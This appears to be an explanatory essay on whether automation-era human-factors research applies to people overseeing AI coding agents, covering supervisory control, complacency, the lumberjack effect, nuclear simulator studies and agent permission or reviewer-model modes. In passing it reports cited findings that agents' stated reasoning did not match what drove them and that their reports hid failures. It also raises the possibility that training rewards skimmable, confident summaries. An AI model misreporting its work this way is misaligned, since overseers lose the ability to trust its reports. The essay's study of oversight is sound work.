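# Do human-factors findings from the automation era apply to AI agents and other high-stakes settings?

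## What automation research studied, and what AI agents ask of their supervisors

Human factors is the study of how people and equipment work together. Since the Second World War, much of it has dealt with people who control machines. As computers took over the moment-to-moment control of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, the research turned to the people who monitored the automation. Researchers asked how well people notice faults in a machine that rarely fails, how much they trust it, and how they cope when they have to take back control. The machines they studied were autopilots, alarms and process controllers, which followed fixed rules or did one narrow job.

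People now also supervise LLM agents, which are systems that use a large language model to plan a piece of work and carry it out with tools, such as by running code or sending messages. Writers on these agents often draw on the older automation research. For example, the blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies a 1983 paper about process plants to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. To judge whether the older research applies to AI agents, we need to know what it studied.

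### The operator and the plant

In a chemical plant, a computer reads the sensors and moves the valves to keep temperature, pressure and flow at their target values. An operator in the control room sets the targets and occasionally changes them, watches the displays, and steps in if the computer can no longer hold the process steady.

Researchers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name to an analogy with the head of a human team, who gives general directions, leaves the details to subordinates and gets back a summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must close the control loop itself, sensing the process and acting on it without waiting for the person. The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning what the computer should do, instructing it, monitoring it while making small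 adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning something for the next plan. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts diagnosis as a further step between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

Before the computer arrived, the same operator moved the valves by hand. An experienced operator brought the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions. A beginner overshot, corrected and overshot again, so the output swung above and below the target.

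### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about what happens to that skill once the computer does the routine work. The five-page paper argues from earlier studies and Bainbridge's knowledge of process control, and contains no experiment of its own.

Designers who think of operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. These tasks are usually to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

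Operators who only monitor a process lose the practice they need to take over. Physical skills, especially timing, decay without use, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may make the process swing back and forth, as a beginner would, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the clumsy correction is causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. They acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what follows, so classroom instruction is a poor substitute.

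The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has not had that time and must act on very little information. The computer hands over control when something is wrong with the process, which is when the operator should be more skilled and less busy than usual.

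Bainbridge cites psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controller may also mask a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate.

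Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only assess whether the outcome looks acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

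Two predictions follow. First, the automated plants of 1983 still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would never acquire. Second, operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge proposed fairly modest remedies. Operators would control the process by hand for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible, and processes that were simple and cheap to stop would shut down automatically.

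Bainbridge based the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators on studies, but the worry about the next generation was a forecast. The paper also reports Ephrath and Young's finding that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performed better with the autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where much more was going on. This result is a reason not to read the paper as a case against automation as such. Even in 1983, the effect of automation seemed to depend on how much else the person had to do.

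### How researchers gathered the evidence

Accident reports come from real work with real stakes, and they are the best source on what can go wrong, but analyzing them is slow. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a study of nuclear plant failures whose analysts needed nearly 120 hours to reconstruct the decisions in each event, and had only four major events to study. Operators' memories of an incident are also open to bias. Finally, accident reports don't provide error rates. A report can establish that one crew overlooked a warning, but not how many crews with the same equipment would have caught it.

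Simulators let an experimenter stage a rare fault for one professional crew after another in a realistic control room and record everything. But a staged fault is no longer rare, which may change how people behave. Each crew's actions also affect what happens next, so no two runs are quite alike. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators may not react to a simulated emergency as they would to a real one.

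The most controlled evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where the participants are often students who divide their attention among several tasks on one screen. In a task devised by Tulga and Sheridan, blocks move across a display at different speeds, and the participant has to work on them before a deadline but cannot complete them all. A block's width determines how long it takes, and its area determines the reward. Researchers can change one factor at a time in these experiments and count errors over many trials. They can also use signal detection theory to distinguish an inability to see faults from a reluctance to report them.

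The weak point of laboratory studies is their participants. Sheridan and Hennessy, reporting on a workshop of nine specialists, accept college students for research on basic perceptual and motor skills but find them "very difficult to justify" in studies of decision making. One reason is that a newcomer's performance on a simple monitoring task nearly stabilises after 10 to 20 hours of practice, while control skill in a full industrial plant keeps improving for hundreds or thousands of hours. The workshop advised organisations not to base design recommendations on laboratory results alone. The same caution applies to what follows, because a precise figure from this field is likely to come from the kind of study whose participants least resemble working operators.

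### Terms

Researchers needed words for what they saw in these studies, and several of them sound like everyday English but have narrower meanings.

The *degree of automation* is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. A computer that closes a valve, for example, automates more than one that only displays a rising temperature. *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) describes the degree of automation as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, which Sheridan and Verplanck divided into ten levels in 1978. A high degree tends to help more while the machine works and hurt more when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, and it also appears in slides hosted by NASA.

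*Situation awareness* is the supervisor's grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what comes next. For example, an operator with situation awareness knows that the temperature is climbing because a new batch has started heating, and that it should level off in ten minutes. The operators who arrived early were trying to build up something close to this before their shift.

*Complacency* means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, as when an operator stops comparing a gauge with its backup although the gauge sticks every few weeks. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator shuts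 down pump A because the display shows a fault there, although the noise is plainly coming from pump B. Researchers do not agree on where one ends and the other begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, so missing an unflagged fault counts as complacency under their definition.

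*Trust* is an attitude towards the machine, and *reliance* is the behaviour of using it or accepting its output. An operator can rely on a machine without trusting it much, for example by leaving a controller running because there is no time to do its job by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy add that behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual reliability. An operator who finds it untrustworthy spends time checking it and beyond some point prefers to do the job without it. But they also mention evidence that relative novices sometimes handed a task to a computer although they could have done it better and faster themselves.

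### One agent session

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why the checkout charges some customers twice and fix it.

The developer has chosen to see a plan first. The agent reads the shop's code, runs a few commands to explore it, and proposes a fix. The payment request goes out a second time whenever the bank is slow to answer, so the agent plans to attach an identifier to each order, which will let the system discard repeats. This is the developer's first chance to act. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. The developer can also rewrite the plan directly.

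Once the work begins, the agent edits files and runs commands. In Claude Code's manual mode, it stops before most of these actions and shows a permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve or reject that one action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, from an announcement that argues for fewer prompts. Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it does not establish complacency, because approving nearly all commands is correct if nearly all of them are harmless. To show complacency, one would need to know how many harmful commands users approved.

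In many sessions the developer will see few or no approval prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the person. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable option that, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, leaves the final approval to a separate reviewer agent. This resembles the arrangement Bainbridge described, because the machine handles the routine approvals and leaves the difficult ones to a person who has had less practice at approving.

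A developer who is watching can also interrupt at any time. Press accounts of an Anthropic usage study from early 2026 agree that experienced users let the agent run with less approval, but differ somewhat on interruptions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they intervene not much more often than before.

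Finally, the agent reports that it has finished, and the developer reviews the result, perhaps by reading every changed line, trying the checkout by hand, or just seeing that the tests pass. Osmani thinks checking is moving towards evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. But there can still be silent defects, errors that the visible checks do not reveal. Suppose the agent built its identifier from the customer's name and the contents of the basket. All the tests pass and nobody pays twice, but a customer who deliberately orders the same thing again an hour later never receives the second parcel.

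Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. The division of labour is clear, although the percentages are rough because a language model classified the decisions by reading transcripts.

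The settings matter as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and argues that an agent's makers can choose among them regardless of the agent's capabilities. The developer at the shop may take on several of these roles within an hour, acting as something like a collaborator while rewriting the plan, an approver when answering the prompts, and an observer once auto mode is on.

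The developer does broadly what the plant operator did: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. But findings measured on operators may not hold for developers. A finding might apply only in direction, so that a developer's attention to the agent also fades as a session goes on. It might apply in size, so that attention fades by as much, or even down to the numerical cut-off, so that half an hour is the limit for developers too. The question for each finding is whether it also describes developers and, if so, in which of these senses.

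## The arguments for and against carrying the findings over

Studies can more easily show that an older finding holds for AI agents in direction than that the effect has the same size or threshold. Confirming the direction does not by itself justify reusing the older study's number.

### Why direction does not settle the threshold

In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers could not effectively monitor an unreliable aid for spotting conflicts between aircraft, and they detected conflicts better without it. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reports this result along with a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Participants using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and the Copilot users who finished were no faster. Both studies suggest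 that people can do worse with an aid than with a simpler tool or none. Neither study establishes how reliable an aid would have to be to improve performance.

A simple calculation shows why the answer may differ between the two settings. Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a job by hand and C minutes to check a machine's version, which is right with probability r. If it is wrong, the person discards it and does the job by hand. The average time with the machine is then C + (1 − r)H, which is less than H only if r is greater than C/H.

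Suppose two jobs each take an hour by hand. One is a maintenance schedule, which a planner can check against a list of constraints in 15 minutes. The other is a change to unfamiliar code, which takes 45 minutes to read properly. If a wrong result means redoing the job by hand, every ten-point drop in the machine's reliability adds an average of six minutes to either job, so the effect has the same direction and size in both. But the machine saves time on the schedule once it is right more than 25% of the time, and on the code only above 75%. A machine that is right half the time would save the planner an average of 15 minutes but add 15 minutes to the programmer's work.

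This assumes that checking always reveals a wrong answer. If it doesn't, the cut-off also depends on how much harm a missed error does, which differs even more between a control tower and an online shop.

### The case for transfer

People who want to carry the findings over point out that, although the machine is new, the person supervising it has the same attention and memory as a plant operator in 1983 and loses skills through disuse in the same way. Haldar, who blogs about AI agents, complains that the AI community has largely ignored the older research and talks as though language models created the problem, when they only gave it a new form.

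Simkute and colleagues set out the parallels in the most detail. They reviewed user studies of generative AI, mostly of programmers using tools like Copilot, and matched the users' difficulties with ones that automation researchers had already described in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

Many of the parallels between earlier automation and AI tools concern the move from producing work to evaluating it. Pilots given a system that detected nearby traffic reported spending their effort on understanding the system instead of flying, and some programmers said that working with Copilot felt like proofreading. Automation also breaks up familiar sequences of steps. A physician whose routine has lost a step may forget to log a dose and then give it again, and programmers found that long suggestions pushed them into writing code before they had settled on a design. Suggestions also interrupted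 programmers mid-thought, whereas earlier experiments had found that people cope better with interruptions between subtasks.

Simkute and colleagues also describe how automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Autopilots reduced pilots' work in straight flight, when they had little to do anyway, but added reprogramming during the landing. Programmers were likewise most confident using generative AI for simple, repetitive code.

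Some of these parallels are closer than others. Stock traders who switched from making trades to monitoring automated ones could not follow them in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more. Copilot users likewise had more suggestions than they could read, so they scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. The parallel about lost feedback is looser. Automation deprived pilots and plant operators of smells and vibrations they had used to judge the state of the machine. Programmers who asked Copilot instead of searching the web missed the discussions and alternative answers on forums, which are valuable but don't show what the machine is doing at that moment.

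A paper that sets out to collect parallels is also unlikely to identify automation-era findings that failed to reappear. And the programmers in these studies were mostly accepting or rejecting suggestions while they wrote. An agent that works alone for several minutes does not interrupt the programmer this way, but it leaves much more to read at the end.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the case for carrying the findings over to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question assumptions, so they get worse at both. People who first encounter a type of task through an agent may never learn to do it themselves. Supervisors who don't understand the work well fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which even experienced developers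 assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests, and that the agent would follow its plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that was absent from the plant Bainbridge described. Companies train language models partly on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company counts their approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervision even worse. Pilots who accepted an autopilot's behaviour did not change the autopilot by doing so. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have no data on whether it is happening.

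Their evidence that skills fade is also indirect. The brain measurements they cite come from people writing essays with a language model, and their evidence that it is hard to stay attentive to coding agents comes partly from users' self-reports. These findings give some support to the claim that skills fade, but they do not show how quickly a developer who supervises agents loses the ability to debug.

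Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and keep track of. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Both replies make it more plausible that the old findings point the right way for agents, but they weaken the case for reusing the old numbers. If agents are harder to supervise than earlier machines, a figure measured in a cockpit will probably be too optimistic for them. If agents change that quickly, a figure measured on this year's agents may go out of date too.

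### The case against

The argument against carrying the findings over begins with how the machines behave. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that supervisory control is poorly suited to AI systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets and can be adapted to many tasks. A supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like. If a reactor should be at 80 degrees and the display reads 95, the operator knows something is wrong and has a procedure for it. A foundation model can respond differently to the same request, and the range of its possible outputs is practically unlimited. Nobody can list its abnormal outputs in advance, so nobody can fully specify when a supervisor should step in or what they should do.

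AI models are poor at detecting when a task is beyond them, so they may not request help when they need it. Providers update them regularly, so what a supervisor learned about one version may not hold for the next. It is also hard to design a display that shows enough about such a system without overwhelming the person reading it.

People also judge an agent's work differently. An operator compares a reading with a target, while an agent's supervisor often reads prose or code. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, warns that fluent language makes a system appear more competent than it is. When he used language models to explore the literature for that paper, they invented titles with plausible author names, attached real concepts to the wrong papers and gave wrong years. An operator can sometimes see that a gauge is stuck, but a reader has to look up an invented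 reference to discover that it doesn't exist.

An agent can also give reasons for what it did, which is an advantage over a valve controller if the reasons are accurate. But Mitchell and colleagues, on the other side of this debate, cite work in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other work in which their reports concealed failures.

Tsamados and colleagues favour replacing supervision with human–machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and reassign parts of it as circumstances change. Lyons, Sycara and Lewis (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe this as a move away from the study of human–automation interaction. Teaming is attractive for a developer and an agent who redraft a plan together, since neither simply watches the other. It helps less when the developer has to decide whether the finished work is sound. Tsamados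 and colleagues observe that teaming research has concentrated on performance and has not made human control central. They also think teaming's most demanding requirement, a shared understanding of the task and of each party's abilities, is especially hard to meet with foundation models.

The two sides overlap, because the papers that object to carrying the findings over also draw on automation-era work. Tsamados and colleagues explain why supervision fails by citing Patriot missile crews who commonly lost track of the air picture, and operators at Three Mile Island who could neither diagnose the failure nor fix it. Simões-Marques calls agents a "paradigm shift" but proposes ecological interface design, a method developed for places like nuclear power plants that shows operators the constraints on a process. Applied to an agent, it would replace a progress bar with a live map from the user's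 goal down to the individual commands. Both papers dispute the assumption that the supervisor's job is the same, but neither gives a reason to think that people supervising agents pay better attention or trust more wisely than operators did.

Part of that objection also applies less to current agents. In 2024, Tsamados and colleagues were thinking largely of systems that needed regular prompting and a person to verify each output, which does sound unlike a process plant. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again closes a loop on its own, as supervisory control in the strict sense requires. In this respect, agents resemble automation-era systems more than chatbots did.

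### Mechanisms and parameters

A middle view is that the mechanisms carry over but the parameters have to be measured for each job. In the arithmetic above, the mechanism is the trade-off between checking and doing, which applies to both the planner and the programmer, and the parameters are C and H.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), by the situation-awareness researcher Mica Endsley, comes close to this view. It argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and that AI adds new difficulties, such as limitations that people cannot see. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of specialists wrote for the Air Force, similarly treats AI as "a form of highly capable automation". It lists known problems that it expects to persist, including loss of manual skill and people's tendency to repeat the machine's errors, and calls for new research where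 AI differs, for instance on systems that learn.

The committee's confidence varies from chapter to chapter. In the introduction, it states that the known problems apply to AI, but in a later chapter it says only that the lumberjack effect and related findings "may be relevant". In that later chapter, it also warns that people will be furthest out of the loop when AI completes a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. Coding agents do this, but the report came out before ChatGPT, so the warning is a prediction about such agents rather than a result obtained with them.

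The lumberjack effect is a good test of the middle view. It is plausible that the more an agent does, the worse things go when it fails, but even someone sure of this mechanism has no obvious way to estimate its size. The effect relates performance to the degree of automation, and it is hard to assign a degree to an agent that proposes a plan and half an hour later runs forty commands unattended. The National Academies record a dispute over whether scales for degree of automation have a scientific basis at all, with Endsley and Kaber among those who defend them. Researchers also disagree about how far the effect holds for experienced crews in control rooms.

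The middle view seems right about the numbers, but it may overstate how far the mechanisms carry over, since a real mechanism can have no effect when the conditions it depends on are absent. Competing tasks lead to complacency, and a developer who answers email while an agent works has them. The finding may not hold, even in direction, for a developer who reads a single plan with nothing else to do.

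Better measurements would help, but few exist. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial verification tasks. Statisticians can reweight an old result to account for a different mix of participants, but they would still need to measure how long it takes to check an agent's code.

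An organisation can still act when it knows only the direction of an effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and regular practice without AI, all of which are worth trying if attention and skill fade at all. But knowing the direction isn't enough to decide how long a session should last before a break. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. They mean this as a test of the supervisor, but the results could also help to set the length of the session.

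### Four machines compared

An autopilot, a plant alarm, a clinical decision aid and a coding agent typically differ as follows.

| | Autopilot | Plant alarm | Clinical decision aid | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to act** | Seconds near the ground, longer at cruising height | Often minutes, while the process continues | Minutes to days, depending on the patient | As long as the developer likes if the agent waits; almost none if it runs a command unprompted |
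| **Error signature** | Often a warning or a departure from the set course, sometimes a confusing mode | A false alarm or a missing one | A wrong or missing recommendation, which the patient's record may expose | No fixed form; the work may read well and pass its tests |
| **Stability of reliability** | Fairly stable in familiar conditions | Stable until the sensor or the process changes | Stable for fixed rules; learned models may do worse on new kinds of patient | Varies by task, by run and by model version |
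| **Reversibility** | The pilot can correct the course but cannot pause the flight | The operator can often shut the process down, but cannot take back a release | The clinician can cancel an order until the patient receives the treatment | Easy for most file edits, impossible for some outside actions |
| **Operator training** | A licence and recurrent simulator practice | Training on the particular plant | Long clinical training, often little of it on the aid | None required |

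Findings about sudden takeovers carry over less well to developers because, unlike pilots, they can stop the machine and think. Bainbridge's operators struggled partly because the process kept running while they worked out what was happening. If an agent stops when it gets stuck, the developer can spend half an hour reading before changing anything, so studies of pilots and plant operators should overstate the danger. They should also overstate the problem of vigilance decrement, because a developer doesn't have to watch the agent work. The session leaves a record that a rested person can review the next morning.

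How much of this advantage remains depends on the employer. *AI and the ironies of automation* concedes that office work seldom involves the critical conditions of an industrial plant, but argues that companies buy AI for speed and then expect people to check its output at a matching pace. This brings back the time pressure, although an office manager, unlike a pilot's manager, can remove it. The advantage also depends on having the right record to check. An agent's own summary may leave out the failure, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions.

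The vigilance findings also may not carry over because agents' errors have no fixed signature. In a typical vigilance experiment, the participants know what they are looking for. A developer who reviews an agent's work often doesn't, so sensitivity, the ability to tell a fault from normal output, should be lower from the first minute. This could make the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, smaller, because somebody who catches 30% of faults at the start of a watch has less room to decline than somebody who catches 90%. A study that found only a slight decline among developers might therefore look reassuring even if their detection had been poor throughout. Automated tests help because a failing test is about as easy to recognise as an alarm, but developers still have to find the errors that no test covers.

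The findings on trust and complacency are harder to apply to AI agents because an agent's reliability can change with an update or from one task to the next. Calling a supervisor complacent assumes that the supervisor could have learned the system's error rate. After an update, a developer may trust an agent too little and keep checking for mistakes that the new version no longer makes. A developer may also trust an agent too much, after seeing it do well on routine code, and rely on it for a task where it often fails. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI especially just outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a new language. The older research suggests that over-reliance follows a long run of good performance, but an agent may have performed well because its tasks were easy.

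Reversibility mainly affects when to intervene. If a mistake takes a minute to undo, a developer can reasonably let the agent continue at a level of suspicion that would justify taking the controls of an aircraft. Cockpit thresholds would therefore have developers stepping in too often. For actions that reach the outside world, the same thresholds can have them stepping in too rarely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency kill switches may not work for agents, particularly when an action is consequential and irreversible. No developer can undo an agent's release of private data, which may take less time than a pilot usually has to react. Even a reversible mistake can't be undone until someone notices it. The shop in the earlier example could restore its old checkout code in minutes, but only after a customer had complained about the missing parcel.

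Studies of professionals are usually preferred to studies of students, but laboratory experiments with novices could be the better guide to agent supervision for effects that depend on familiarity with the machine. Licensed pilots practise emergencies and know their aircraft well. Most people who supervise agents have had no such training, so they are closer to the students in how well they know the machine. Results from professional crews could therefore make agent supervision look safer than it is. The similarity to students does not extend to knowledge of the work, since a senior developer who supervises an agent may have written code for twenty years.

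It is also unclear whether more familiarity with AI would help. Simões-Marques cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance improved people's results on reasoning tasks but led them to overestimate how well they had done. Those who scored higher on AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The study didn't test agent supervision, but it is a reason for caution about assuming that a course on how language models work would prepare developers the way simulator training prepares pilots.

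## Recovering when the automation fails

Simulator training mainly prepares pilots to fly the aircraft themselves when the automation no longer can. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but operators lose situation awareness and recover less well when the automation fails.

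The usual explanation is that people who have less to do on a task turn to other work and stop paying attention to a process that seems to run itself. When the automation fails, they have to find out what state the process is in before they can act. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. The more of that work the system does, the faster and more accurately surgeons should operate when it is right, and the more serious the consequences should be when it is wrong.

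### The meta-analysis

The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens. It combines 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For an agent fixing the online shop's double charges, these stages would be collecting the payment logs, working out why the second charge goes through, choosing a fix and editing the code. The degree of automation counts as higher if the automation reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

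This ranks many systems, but some pairs have no agreed order. One agent might do all of the analysis and leave the choice of fix to the developer. Another might do half of the analysis and then edit the code with the developer's approval. The second agent reaches a later stage but does less of the analysis. None of the 18 experiments included a comparison like this, though a company choosing between coding agents might have to make one.

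Ranking is harder still outside the laboratory. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe rechecking how experts in a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment had classified six scenarios by degree of automation. They counted how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices were active, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual work. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features as they need.

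The meta-analysis also measured effects with ranks, a method Jamieson and Skraaning describe in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Within each study, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and ranked the results according to which differences were statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose people do significantly better with the most automated of three systems than with the other two, with no significant difference between those two. Two of the three pairs are in the predicted order and the third is tied, so tau is 0.82.

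Averaged across studies, tau was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for workload, though the workload figure narrowly missed statistical significance. All four signs agree with the prediction, but tau does not measure how large a difference was. A study in which people took one second longer to recover and a study in which they took ten minutes longer can both score −1. The meta-analysis can therefore support the claim that the direction of these effects carries over to other settings, but not a claim about their size.

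Onnasch and colleagues also found that harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This is the closest the meta-analysis comes to a threshold. A coding agent that edits files is already past it, so the finding is no use for choosing between two such agents. It is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to ask an agent for a diagnosis or a finished fix.

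Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave them a futuristic task that only partly matched their expertise. That leaves one study of airline pilots and one of air traffic controllers. Of the four, only the controllers' study measured performance after a failure, and it scored zero on every measure.

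This is the 2005 experiment described earlier, in which controllers detected conflicts better without an unreliable aid. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the method recorded no effect. It gives the same score to a small study that finds a difference but cannot confirm it as to a study that finds nothing. The zero is therefore weak evidence that professionals are not subject to the lumberjack effect. But it does mean that the pooled result for failures comes almost entirely from students.

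### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The experiment was not designed to test for it. The 2018 slides date what appears to be the same experiment to 2002, long before the meta-analysis.

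Eight crews of three worked through four scenarios, each with a different version of a computerised procedure system. In one version they carried out the procedure by hand, and in the other three the computer did progressively more of it. The crew began by testing the plant's pressure relief system for about half an hour, opening and closing 16 valves. One relief valve stuck open, which stopped the procedure system from continuing. A separate disturbance followed, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to close another valve behind it to avoid losing coolant.

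More automation did not measurably slow or worsen the crews' handling of the fault, nor did it measurably reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction. According to the figures in the slides, the upward trend was large, but the differences between the four versions were only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because a valve had failed rather than the procedure system. A working support system may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so it would not be surprising if more support did no harm. They thought a proper test needed the procedure system to disappear without warning or recommend a wrong step.

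They also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. And because the questionnaire came after the scenario, a crew that had been confused for ten minutes could have worked everything out before answering it.

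The operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop and cooperating with the system in the more automated versions, and these differences were statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more, because these questions addressed the lumberjack effect most directly. The ratings may only reflect a dislike of unfamiliar equipment, but experienced operators may also have noticed a risk that did not show up in four scenarios.

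Two objections concerned the experiment's design. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better routine performance comes with worse recovery. It also had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real difference.

The two researchers replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They conceded that the original experiment may have been a weak test of effects on response time and task performance. When they added data from two more scenarios in the same series, they again found no significant effect on either (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They reported a statistical power of 0.94 for this larger analysis.

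With eight crews, a comparison between two versions has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences, which is a very large effect. In a 2025 student experiment described below, higher automation slowed recovery by 0.46 standard deviations. If the effect in the control room were also 0.46 standard deviations of the crews' differences, a study with eight crews would detect it about one time in five. The crews also varied widely in whether they thought of closing the second valve at all, which makes a difference between versions harder to detect.

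The larger analysis is better, but its power of 0.94 also assumes an effect of a certain size. If the extra scenarios came from the same eight crews, they add little evidence about how other crews would do. Knowing the range of delays compatible with the data would help a plant's designers judge whether even the longest would matter, which they cannot judge from a p-value.

The slides describe two more simulator experiments, and neither settles the question. In the first, also from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on recovery, awareness or workload. But the participants were mostly engineers (the slides' summary table lists them as licensed operators), they worked alone, and they could ignore the procedure system. The second, from 2009, used automation that could take a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched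 the recordings for moments when operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases, but concluded that performance had not declined as expected. That study was exploratory and used only a high level of automation.

Together, the nuclear results make it hard to believe that more automation always produces a large effect, but they don't show that trained crews are immune. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they call its application to such settings an open issue. That seems right, and it means neither side has a usable estimate for experts. Designers go beyond the evidence if they cite the meta-analysis as proof that licensed crews will recover badly, or the eight crews as proof that they will recover well.

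### What counts as a failure

The disagreement about the valve led to a wider debate. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by the same two researchers, argues that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad. Narrow definitions include only breakdowns of the automation itself, while broad ones include any behaviour the operator did not expect, even if the machine did exactly what its manual describes.

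The two researchers reviewed aviation accidents and incidents and proposed several types of failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation breaks, for example from a power loss or a programming error. In a systemic failure, the automation does what its designers intended, but the conditions are wrong for it. This happened on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, where a faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to reduce power too early during the approach. A third type is poor interaction between the crew and the automation, as when it changes mode without the crew noticing. Most experiments have used sudden, unexplained losses of function or simple takeovers, and very few have staged a systemic failure.

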